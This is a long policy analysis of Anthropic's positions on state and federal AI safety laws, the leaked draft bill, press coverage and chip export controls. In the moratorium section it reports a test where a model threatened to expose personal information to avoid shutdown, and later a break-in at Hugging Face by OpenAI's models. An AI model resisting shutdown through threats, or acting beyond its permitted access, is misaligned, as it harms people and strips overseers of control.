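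The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every 75 minutes at its October 2025 revenue run rate. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, and it applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for it. Some published accounts give a higher maximum. The United States Studies Centre, for example, reports fines of up to $10 million for repeated violations, a figure that is not in the enacted law and probably comes from an earlier draft.

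### The endorsement and the opposition

Two technology trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber for Progress, lobbied against SB 53. Two executives at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, warned that state AI bills could violate the Constitution by restricting interstate commerce. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to Newsom urging him not to pass AI rules that would drive startups out of California. Anthropic endorsed a bill that much of its industry opposed, although by then the bill had strong support in the Legislature. The endorsement was probably more useful with Newsom, who had vetoed the previous bill, than with legislators.

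Anthropic worried that the bill's computing threshold might miss some powerful models, thought developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. Fixing these shortcomings would make the law stricter, which shows how far the company had moved since its July 2024 letter. It had then wanted the state to be able to raise the threshold and had tried to abolish the agency that would have issued safety guidance. The enacted law only lets California's Department of Technology recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting in 2027.

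Anthropic did not list liability among SB 53's shortcomings. The law's fines closely follow Anthropic's 2024 proposal, but Anthropic had offered that proposal as part of a deal in which developers would also be liable after a catastrophe. SB 53 is close to the transparency-only law that Amodei had warned was too weak, though it leaves existing liability law in place.

This supports the critics who think Anthropic settles for too little. The company may have concluded that liability couldn't pass, which would fit Amodei's account that another company's opposition forced the bill's author to weaken a stronger draft. But Anthropic could have endorsed the bill and still asked for liability to be added later, as it did with its other three requests.

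### What the endorsement cost Anthropic

Anthropic was already making most of the public disclosures that SB 53 requires. It published system cards, the long safety documents that companies release with new models, and under the law a system card can serve as the required transparency report if it contains the right information. The Legislature acknowledged in the law that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

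According to the 2025 news article *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*, two of Anthropic's rivals had released models without safety reports. Google published a report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model at the time, only after releasing it, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1.

| Duty | Anthropic before SB 53 | Google and OpenAI before SB 53 | What the law added |
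|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, since 2023 | Yes | Ten required topics |
| Follow the framework | Voluntary | Voluntary | Fines for all three |
| Publish a safety report by the time of release | System cards | Reports, with gaps | Little for Anthropic, a firm deadline for the others |
| Report critical incidents to California | No such duty | No such duty | A new duty for all three |
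| Send California summaries of risks from internal use | No such duty | No such duty | A new duty for all three |

SB 53 might have allowed OpenAI to release GPT-4.1 without a report, because the law requires reports only for models above a computing threshold and OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power it used. Even so, the law changed Google's and OpenAI's habits more than Anthropic's, although those two companies mostly had to publish on time what they usually published anyway.

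SB 53 did limit Anthropic, which could no longer release a model and write the report afterward, ignore its own framework or keep a serious incident secret from the state. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. In an accompanying post, Anthropic praised SB 53 for giving developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures. It also argued that, because of the law, commitments to openness "can't be abandoned quietly later", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025).

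The word "quietly" matters because a company can still abandon a commitment if it explains why. Anthropic also put its legal commitments in a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary one. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law, so Anthropic can probably drop a promise made only in the voluntary policy without breaking that rule. It still can't mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. This weakens the argument that supporting SB 53 bound Anthropic to its promises.

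The largest cost was probably political, since Sacks's attack came five weeks after the endorsement.

### New York's RAISE Act

Anthropic was less supportive of a stricter New York bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the Legislature passed in June 2025. The bill would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Jack Clark wrote on X that Anthropic had given feedback on the bill and still had concerns. He found its definitions unclear and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents too short, and thought developers might not get a chance to correct a problem before facing penalties. He also warned that multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations were "a real risk to smaller companies".

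The bill's author, Assembly member Alex Bores, replied that this last claim was misleading because RAISE applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power for a final training run. He was right that few small companies could have spent that much. Bores also pointed out that New York's financial firms already had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. He had reason to play down the burdens of a bill he wanted passed, but anyone could check the threshold in its text. The argument about small companies was the weakest of Clark's objections, and it resembled the one opponents of SB 53 were making in California.

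Governor Kathy Hochul signed a revised version of New York's bill that December. OpenAI had pressed her to match California's law rather than exceed it, according to Terms.Law (2026). The original bill's audit requirement disappeared after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). WIRED later credited Anthropic with supporting New York's law. Anthropic may have supported the final version, but it had criticized the tougher original. At the time, Clark wanted any state law to focus narrowly on transparency.

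By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had changed its position. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. This came about a year after Clark's posts and followed the release of Mythos, which Amodei gave as his reason for wanting stricter laws. Anthropic still thought only the federal government should be able to block a model, although Fernandez called this an evolving conversation. On that point, its position was still weaker than the bill New York legislators had passed in 2025.

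### Two bills in Illinois

In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444. According to Fortune (2026), the bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability if their models caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, including in disasters involving biological or nuclear weapons. The protection would have applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tolomia (2026) in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*.

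If a developer carelessly skipped a safety test and its model contributed to an accident, the bill would have let victims sue if the accident seriously injured 90 people, but if it injured 110, they would have had to show that the developer had been reckless. The bill would therefore have removed the threat of a lawsuit for careless developers in the cases where Anthropic had argued in 2024 that the threat was most useful.

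Fernandez said Anthropic opposed SB 3444, which he called a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". He exaggerated, because developers would still have been liable for smaller disasters and for reckless or intentional harm. But most people harmed by an AI disaster would have to sue for carelessness, and the bill would have removed that claim.

Opposing SB 3444 could have cost Anthropic more than supporting SB 53 did. PPC Land (2026), citing Wired, reported that SB 3444's definition of a frontier model would probably have covered Anthropic along with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. Anthropic was therefore arguing against its own legal protection, and it later told investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. This counts against the view that it simply wants to avoid accountability. But Anthropic also benefited from its position, which made it look more responsible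 than its main competitor and matched what it had written about liability two years earlier. If Anthropic thinks its models are less likely than OpenAI's to cause a disaster, it would also expect to lose less from liability.

The second Illinois bill, SB 315, became law on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Illinois became the third state to regulate large frontier developers, after California and New York, and the first to require yearly independent audits. The law takes effect in January 2027, and audits start in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

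The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. This fixes SB 53's reliance on companies to report honestly on themselves, but a company can still pass the audit by following a weak framework.

Anthropic called itself the "first AI lab to support this bill" in a statement that the Illinois Senate Democrats published with the sponsor's announcement of SB 315. OpenAI supported it too. The House passed it unanimously and five senators voted against it, according to Capitol News Illinois. The audit was a new legal duty, but Anthropic's 2024 safety framework had already promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. Anthropic's support for SB 315 is therefore good evidence that it would back a law stricter than SB 53, but weak evidence that it would back one requiring something it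 hadn't already promised to do.

### Did Anthropic push for stronger bills elsewhere?

In his December 2026 post, Amodei said that after SB 53 Anthropic had pushed for stronger bills in five other states. Terms.Law described the company's theory as a ratchet, in which each state goes further than the last. The table compares Amodei's claim with the public record in five states where legislators considered frontier AI bills.

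| State | Was the bill stronger than SB 53? | Outcome | Public evidence of Anthropic's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, yearly audits and higher repeat fines | Signed in July 2026 | Statement of support in the sponsor's announcement |
| Massachusetts | Yes, independent evaluations every four months | Proposed in the Senate | News reports that it broke with other large companies |
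| New York, RAISE | The 2025 bill was, but legislators dropped its audits | Signed in December 2025 | Clark criticized the stronger version |
| Utah, HB 286 | Partly, with child protection plans and fines of up to $3 million | Died in March 2026 | None in the sponsor's announcement |
| Tennessee, HB 1898 and its Senate companion | Yes at first, with outside audits | Passed the House, died in the Senate in April 2026 | None in the legislative records |

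There is good evidence for the claim in Illinois and Massachusetts. The Information reported the split over the Massachusetts bill, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* repeated it. New York doesn't fit the claim well, because its stronger bill came before SB 53 and Anthropic's known comments on that bill were critical.

For Utah and Tennessee, the only support for the claim is Amodei's own statement. In Utah, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia credited AI experts and child safety groups with helping to write his bill, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. PYMNTS reported that the White House told legislators in a February letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reported that the bill was dead when the session closed on 6 March.

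The Tennessee bill, also backed mostly by Republicans, passed the House on 16 April, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group, had objected to the bill's audits, arguing that they would favor large companies. According to an analyst cited by StateScoop (2026), legislators had narrowed the bill considerably after a White House review. BillTrack50 (2026) lists the Senate version as dead on 24 April.

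The silence doesn't prove Amodei was wrong. Lobbyists often work without public credit, and in early 2026 a Republican sponsor had little reason to advertise help from a company fighting with the White House. State lobbying registrations could show whether Anthropic had lobbyists in each state, and letters to the sponsors would show what it asked for. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the letters.

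CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found signs of an emerging consensus around safety frameworks in bills from California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. This is what one would expect if Amodei's strategy of starting small were working, though SB 53's critics could reply that safety frameworks are also the easiest requirement for large companies to meet.

### How reporters covered the endorsement and the Illinois dispute

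Most news coverage of the endorsement explained the bill and reported Anthropic's view of it. KQED (2025) fits *company's reason only* because it reported Amodei's case for the bill and no other explanation of the company's support. NBC News described SB 53 as the first broad set of legal requirements for large AI developers in the United States, and *Anthropic Backs SB 53* (Ticong, 2025) summarized the bill's requirements for eWeek. Neither goes beyond *company's reason only*. Bloomberg Government's short December items on the compliance plan fit the same label.

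Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that the bill mostly formalized existing practice, so reporters could easily have learned this. KQED's article included the point as Amodei's evidence that compliance was affordable. The earlier article on rivals' missing safety reports also mentioned it, and noted that SB 53 could make companies publish more than they did. Neither article drew a conclusion about Anthropic's motive.

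Fortune's report on SB 3444 also fits the *company's reason only* category. It presented the disagreement as the latest round in a feud between Anthropic and OpenAI and quoted Fernandez's explanation at length. The feud suggested a possible motive, but Fortune didn't mention that the shield Anthropic opposed would have protected Anthropic too.

The best candidate for *interest examined* is Maxwell Zeff's newsletter for WIRED in the summer of 2026, which combined an interview with Fernandez and Zeff's own analysis. Fernandez said it was hard to imagine a startup reaching $500 million in annual revenue. Zeff answered that Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral, all potential competitors of Anthropic, had each raised billions of dollars and might reach it soon. He gave no revenue figures for them and didn't estimate what compliance would cost, so his test was rough. He thought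 Anthropic would do better to argue that any company able to build a powerful model should follow the same rules, because the risks are the same whoever builds it.

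## Federal override of state AI laws, from the moratorium to the leaked draft

While California was rewriting SB 53, Congress was considering a bill that would have stopped the state from enforcing it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. The clause, Section 43201(c), created no federal rules to replace the state ones. California House Democrats warned in a letter that it would wipe out state rules, including those on disclosing training data and on using AI to communicate with patients. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) cited the consumer group Public Citizen, which counted at least 200 laws at risk, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars.

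The Senate Commerce Committee softened the clause on 5 June. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) explains that the House version was a direct ban, while the Senate version made federal funding depend on states not regulating AI.

### Anthropic against the moratorium

Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, lobbied members of Congress to vote against the moratorium. Albergotti reported on 30 May that the lobbying had irritated White House officials while other AI companies were seeking closer ties with the government.

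Amodei argued against the moratorium in the New York Times on 5 June. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he called the motives behind it "understandable", because a patchwork of inconsistent state laws could be burdensome and hurt American companies competing with China. But he thought ten years was "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology changing so fast. As evidence of the danger, he described a test in which Anthropic's latest model threatened to expose someone's personal information to avoid being shut down (Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years*).

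Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei objected mainly that Congress was offering nothing in return for the moratorium. Without a federal plan, he wrote, it would bring "the worst of both worlds" (quoted in The Verge Today's *Anthropic’s CEO wrote an op-ed against the proposed 10-year moratorium*). He instead proposed a national transparency standard that would require developers of the most capable models to publish their testing methods, steps to reduce risk and criteria for releasing a model (CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*).

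Anthropic already published most of this, so the standard would have required little more of it. But a company that wanted the lightest possible regulation could have stayed quiet and let the moratorium pass. Anthropic opposed it while the outcome was still in doubt. As late as 25 June, Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) described the industry's success in getting the ban into the bill as a "stunning demonstration" of its influence. Only a handful of Republicans firmly opposed the ban, calling it a giveaway to the biggest technology companies.

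Support then collapsed within a week. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, tried to save the moratorium by cutting it to five years and exempting laws that protect children, artists and workers. Public Citizen said in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) that the new wording "fixes nothing". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Because the vote was so lopsided, it is impossible to tell how much Anthropic's lobbying contributed.

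### New attempts and Anthropic's conditions

The White House tried again that autumn. Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put preemption into the must-pass annual defense bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). A draft executive order that leaked in November blamed state AI laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" (*Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*). The passage closely matched what Sacks had written about Anthropic a month earlier, though it named no company.

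Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to a June blog post by the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group (WLF, 2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the White House still needed Congress to override state AI laws.

In June 2026 Congress had two competing plans. Obernolte and Trahan's House draft proposed suspending state laws for three years in exchange for federal requirements covering transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported four days later that the White House was working with other members of Congress on a separate package, which made the House draft less likely to become law.

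Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who later criticized Anthropic's own draft, thought the House draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed. But in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) also judged that it preempted state laws so broadly that it would do more harm than good as written.

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published on 10 June, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal law met or exceeded "the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, preemption should cover only the specific functions that Congress chose to take over, such as testing for catastrophic risks, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. Anthropic also wanted courts to resolve any ambiguity in the states' favor, and companies that complied with the federal law to remain open to lawsuits under state law.

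These conditions are stricter than anything in Amodei's 2025 article, but the one on blocking dangerous models is hard to apply. The framework lists several options that lawmakers can "mix and match" and says they could begin with a "lighter-touch model", so a federal law with a weak blocking power could still arguably match it. The framework is more definite about evaluators. It recommends published standards and a possible licensing system, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

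Anthropic's influence on the Senate talks is harder to trace. Cruz, Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican majority leader John Thune were working on a bill about the risks of advanced AI. On 10 September 2026, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that her sources considered it the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had added urgency. A day later, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the parties again disagreed about how far the bill should go.

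According to a summary by Newsquawk (2026), Punchbowl, a newsletter about Congress, cited unnamed sources in October in reporting that the three senators had been close to proposing the bill, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. Anthropic may have refused to trade away state laws for a weak federal bill, or it may have thought the federal duties were too strict; the report fits both explanations equally well. The senators' drafts, with Anthropic's comments on them, would show which is right.

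### What the leaked draft would have done

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

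Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically check each developer and its models. The developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell Commerce.

Commerce could not then block the model on its own. Hashim explains that it would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

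Commerce would have to prove that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The figures come from California's SB 53, where they define the risks a company must assess and describe, though a company may also describe smaller ones. The draft instead uses them to limit when the government may act. If an evaluator found that a model could help criminals shut down a group of hospitals, and expected 30 deaths and $400 million in damage, the government could not use the draft's procedure to block the model.

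The word "imminent" would limit the government further. The June framework suggested that an agency could act when a model posed a "significant risk" of catastrophe, and mentioned imminence only as a reason for emergency measures. If a model could help someone make a deadly virus but nobody was known to be trying, the risk would be significant, yet Commerce might struggle to persuade a judge that it was imminent.

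The leaked draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting by frontier developers, including those in California, New York and Illinois. It would have left laws on child safety and civil rights alone. Stanciuc reports that it would also have barred every federal agency and official other than Commerce from suspending a model. State legislatures and courts could not have suspended one because of catastrophic risk either.

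### Comparison with the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework

Most critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, the bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Both required outside evaluators, but in October the FRONTIER Act set standards and licensing requirements for them, while Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves. The two bills treated state laws on frontier AI largely the same way, except that only Anthropic's draft would have stopped states from suspending a model. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft was better on companies' security, on models escaping containment and on the use of AI to automate AI research.

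Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act. According to Transformer, by 4 December her new version would no longer override stronger state laws, but it also set no binding federal safety standards. The October criticism of Anthropic's draft applies only to the earlier version of the act.

Anthropic's own framework is a fairer yardstick, because the company chose its terms and its spokesperson said the draft represented them.

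| Subject | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Published standards, possibly licenses, and safeguards against choosing the most lenient | Registration with Commerce, with no standards or licenses |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Significant risk of catastrophe, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Foreseeable and imminent risk above the thresholds |
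| Who decides | An agency or a court, with emergency measures as an option | A federal court, without deference to Commerce |
| Updating the rules | Yearly review of which developers are covered, and possibly wider powers to make rules | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| State laws | Override only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Override of state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

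The draft kept the framework's general structure of outside evaluation, reporting and a court check, but it narrowed the grounds for blocking a model and left out the standards for evaluators. The narrower blocking power can be defended as one of the framework's lighter options. The missing standards can't be defended that way, and without them the draft didn't meet Anthropic's own condition for overriding state law.

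### The criticism and Anthropic's replies

Bullock objected that, without standards, evaluators would compete to offer developers "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had also warned in June that companies might seek out whichever evaluator would "ask the least of them". The company can't plausibly say that it overlooked the problem, though it may have left out the solution to keep the bill short or easier to pass.

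Weak evaluators would also have made the court procedure less effective. Mowshowitz pointed out that the evaluator, chosen by the developer, would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If a lenient evaluator missed a danger, Commerce would have little evidence to show a judge, who would not have to defer to the department's opinion.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it required the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. That omission is less important because Commerce's petition would be about the harm from leaving the model available. Calvin's stronger point was that the draft would probably have made it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a frontier model, since it would have closed off the state courts.

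Hashim objected that the bill couldn't adapt, because if Commerce could never set standards and the states had lost their power to act, only Congress could strengthen the rules. He found this "indefensible" from a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thought AI systems might be able to fully improve themselves within a year. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, similarly argued that a law that displaces state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can "evolve in time".

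Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics on X. He defended preemption as a normal part of American law, citing federal control of nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He also wrote that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't limit regulation somewhere, so a bill without preemption would lose their votes. The history of the moratorium gives this some support. Preemption with no federal rules failed almost unanimously, and most later federal proposals have paired preemption with federal rules. But the three main proposals before Congress in December would not override stronger state laws. None had passed, so Cimino could still be right about the votes.

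He conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the draft already preserved state whistleblower laws and the right to sue under state common law. Mowshowitz thought this response was better than defending the text but still unacceptable, because the proposed federal standard was not very strong.

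Cimino argued that the power to block a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He compared the procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that the comparison fails because a workplace accident is an ordinary harm, while a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. He added that even in workplaces, the government can get a temporary court order before the employer has been heard.

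Mowshowitz takes the danger of political abuse seriously too, but he wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court afterward. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available until a judge ruled. The company has good reason to fear a hostile government, since a federal court had found two months earlier that the administration illegally retaliated against it. It also has a lot of money at stake. At its August 2026 run rate of $65 billion a year, Anthropic took in about $2.5 billion every two weeks, although blocking a single model would cost it only part of that.

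However, the draft may have left in place the power that had hurt Anthropic most. Cimino wrote that the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or its export controls, which the government used to restrict Anthropic's models in June. That is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's account of a ban on suspension by any other official, unless the draft made an exception for those powers.

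Cimino was more open to changing the damage thresholds. He said they came straight from California law and didn't free companies from liability for smaller harms, but it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz agreed that they were too high, citing the summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as an example.

Amodei went further in his December post, where, according to 凤凰网, he said that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill and that its preemption clause was too broad. He also said he hadn't read it, which is surprising because by his own account he wrote most of Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047. If he didn't read the draft, it is weak evidence of his personal views but still good evidence of what the company's lobbyists were prepared to ask Congress for.

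Anthropic's explanations of the draft also changed. In October its spokesperson said that Congress should act on the draft's policies. A few days later Cimino said the draft translated the company's ideas for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. By December Amodei was calling it a mistake and saying it wasn't part of a major effort to pass a bill. Cimino's and Amodei's accounts are compatible, but the spokesperson's statement is hard to reconcile with Amodei's. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have described the draft as preliminary until critics had read it.

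### One principle or two?

Anthropic says states should give up their powers only in exchange for a strong federal law. This principle could explain why it opposed the moratorium and then drafted a bill that overrides state laws, though the two positions look inconsistent. The moratorium offered no federal law, so the company opposed it. A bill that combined strict national rules with a narrow override would follow the same principle, and Amodei had said in October 2025 that he preferred a national standard to a patchwork of state laws.

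The draft broke that principle because its federal rules were too weak, not because it overrode state laws. In June, Anthropic had set out the federal rules it wanted in exchange for overriding state law, and by October its lobbyists were offering Congress the override in exchange for weaker ones.

Between the two events, a federal override also became more valuable to Anthropic. In June 2025 no state had a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, so blocking the moratorium protected only possible future laws. By October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had such laws, and Illinois would soon require yearly audits. Tech Jacks Solutions noted in an analysis of federal preemption that, for a company operating nationally, the cost of complying with different state rules rises with the number of states.

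The moratorium fight fits the view that Anthropic lobbies for safety, because opposing the moratorium angered the White House and meant giving up a decade of freedom from state regulation. The leaked draft fits the view that Anthropic's interests make its proposals too weak. That view predicted that the company would accept a ceiling on state laws in return for a modest federal standard. Neither event gives much support to the view that Anthropic lobbies to burden its rivals, since a company trying to keep out newcomers would have been more likely to ask for expensive licensing of evaluators than to drop it.

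Carelessness could also explain the draft. Anthropic was negotiating on several bills at once, its chief executive hadn't read this one, and it agreed to rewrite the preemption clause within four days. But a careless error is as likely to make a bill too strict as too weak. The missing evaluator standards, the requirement of an imminent risk and the limits on state courts would all have left government with less power over Anthropic.

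Amodei's latest position is stricter than any of the earlier ones. In June 2026 Anthropic accepted a narrow ceiling on state laws if the federal law was strong enough, but in December Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly be a floor. He also promised that Anthropic would support bills that followed its principles or push to amend those that didn't. If the revised preemption clause still stops states from exceeding the federal rules on evaluation and reporting, it would contradict his position.

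### How reporters covered the moratorium and the draft

In 2025 most reporters relied on Amodei's article. The Hill, CryptoSlate and The Verge's short item all explained Anthropic's opposition in his words, so they fit *company's reason only*. The Hill took its headline from his complaint that the proposal was "too blunt". Albergotti's earlier story for Semafor covered the lobbying and the White House's anger, so it fits *motive not discussed*. Fortune (2025), a November profile of Amodei, mentioned the New York Times article and included a section on criticism of Anthropic, so it is closest to *charge and denial*.

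In October 2026 Stanciuc described the leaked draft bill's provisions in The Next Web, compared them with the FRONTIER Act and quoted both the critics and Anthropic. Her article called the leak "an awkward position" for a company known for seeking tough rules. It fits *charge and denial* because it reports a dispute about how weak the bill was and doesn't calculate what Anthropic would gain.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) was more hostile. Its subheading repeated critics' claims that the bill let technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts". This was misleading, because the threshold concerned deaths and injuries that a model might cause, so the government would not have had to wait for anyone to die. A more accurate criticism would have been that the draft gave the government no way to block a model over smaller disasters.

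| Article | Date | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, Semafor | May 2025 | Motive not discussed |
| The Hill | June 2025 | Company's reason only |
| CryptoSlate | June 2025 | Company's reason only |
| The Verge Today | June 2025 | Company's reason only |
| Fortune | November 2025 | Charge and denial |
| Tech Times UK | October 2026 | Charge and denial |
| Stanciuc, The Next Web | October 2026 | Charge and denial |
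| Bot Mutiny | October 2026 | Company's reason only |
| 凤凰网 | December 2026 | Company's reason only |

Bot Mutiny, a small news site, mostly repeated Politico's account of the draft and the spokesperson's defense of it. 凤凰网 translated Amodei's December post in full and summarized his admissions. It mentioned that both opponents of regulation and safety advocates had criticized Anthropic, but explained the company's strategy in Amodei's terms.

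Once the text was public, reporters wrote more about what the bill would do and about people who disliked it. It was still mostly commentators who connected its clauses to Anthropic's interests, including Hashim and Mowshowitz, whose pieces both count as opinion. None of the news articles in the table fits *interest examined*, although reporters could easily have checked the spokesperson's main claim. Anthropic's framework had been on its website for four months, and its recommendations on evaluators take up less than two pages.

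## Export controls on AI chips

American companies design the best AI chips, so the US government can slow Chinese AI developers by refusing export licenses. Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* described how the rules had tightened. The 2022 rules stopped sales of Nvidia's H100 chip to China but allowed the H800, which the government banned in October 2023. Nvidia could sell the weaker H20 there without a license until April 2025.

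Other controls cover the machines that make chips. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China cannot legally buy. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made this point to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

A company in a third country can still buy chips and pass them on to China. The Biden administration tried to close this gap in January 2025 with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy almost freely. According to Brookings, about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, stayed under a near-total ban, and about 150 others faced limits on how many chips they could import. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion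 Framework* adds that the rule governed where buyers could install the chips and how they had to secure them. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before it was due to take effect.

### What Anthropic asked for

Amodei wrote his January 2025 essay after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released models that came close to American ones at a lower cost. He denied that this showed the controls had failed. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, while he expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips. He argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion. He also wanted the government to ban exports of Nvidia's H20 chip.

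In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House for stronger chip controls, which Semafor noted put it at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia. It made its most detailed request on 29 April in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which asked the Commerce Department to keep the Diffusion Rule in force while considering changes, spend more on enforcement, and check small orders more closely. Buyers in the rule's middle tier could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a license, and Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit this by placing many orders just under the limit.

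Anthropic suggested loosening the controls in one way, by letting middle-tier countries with secure data centers get more chips if they signed agreements with the US government to prevent smuggling. It also asked for export restrictions on some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

As evidence that the controls worked, Anthropic cited the research group Epoch AI, which found that since late 2021 American labs had increased the computing power they used for training about fivefold a year, and Chinese labs about threefold. At those rates, an American lab that started level with a Chinese one would have had about 4.6 times as much after three years. Epoch called one of its estimates for Chinese models speculative, and a slowdown in Chinese growth could have had other causes, but the timing is consistent with the controls having caused it.

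Anthropic's part in the dispute over chip sales to the Gulf was smaller than its critics in the administration suggested. In May 2025 the administration agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Albergotti reported that Ben Buchanan, an Anthropic adviser who had helped design the Diffusion Rule under President Biden, opposed the deal. Anthropic declined to comment. Jack Clark said publicly that month that the United States should want American chips in data centers around the world, but he wanted strong security for those data centers because they could one day resemble factories able to make "both cars and tanks". Clark didn't ask the government to cancel the deal, so Buchanan's opposition is weak evidence of a company position.

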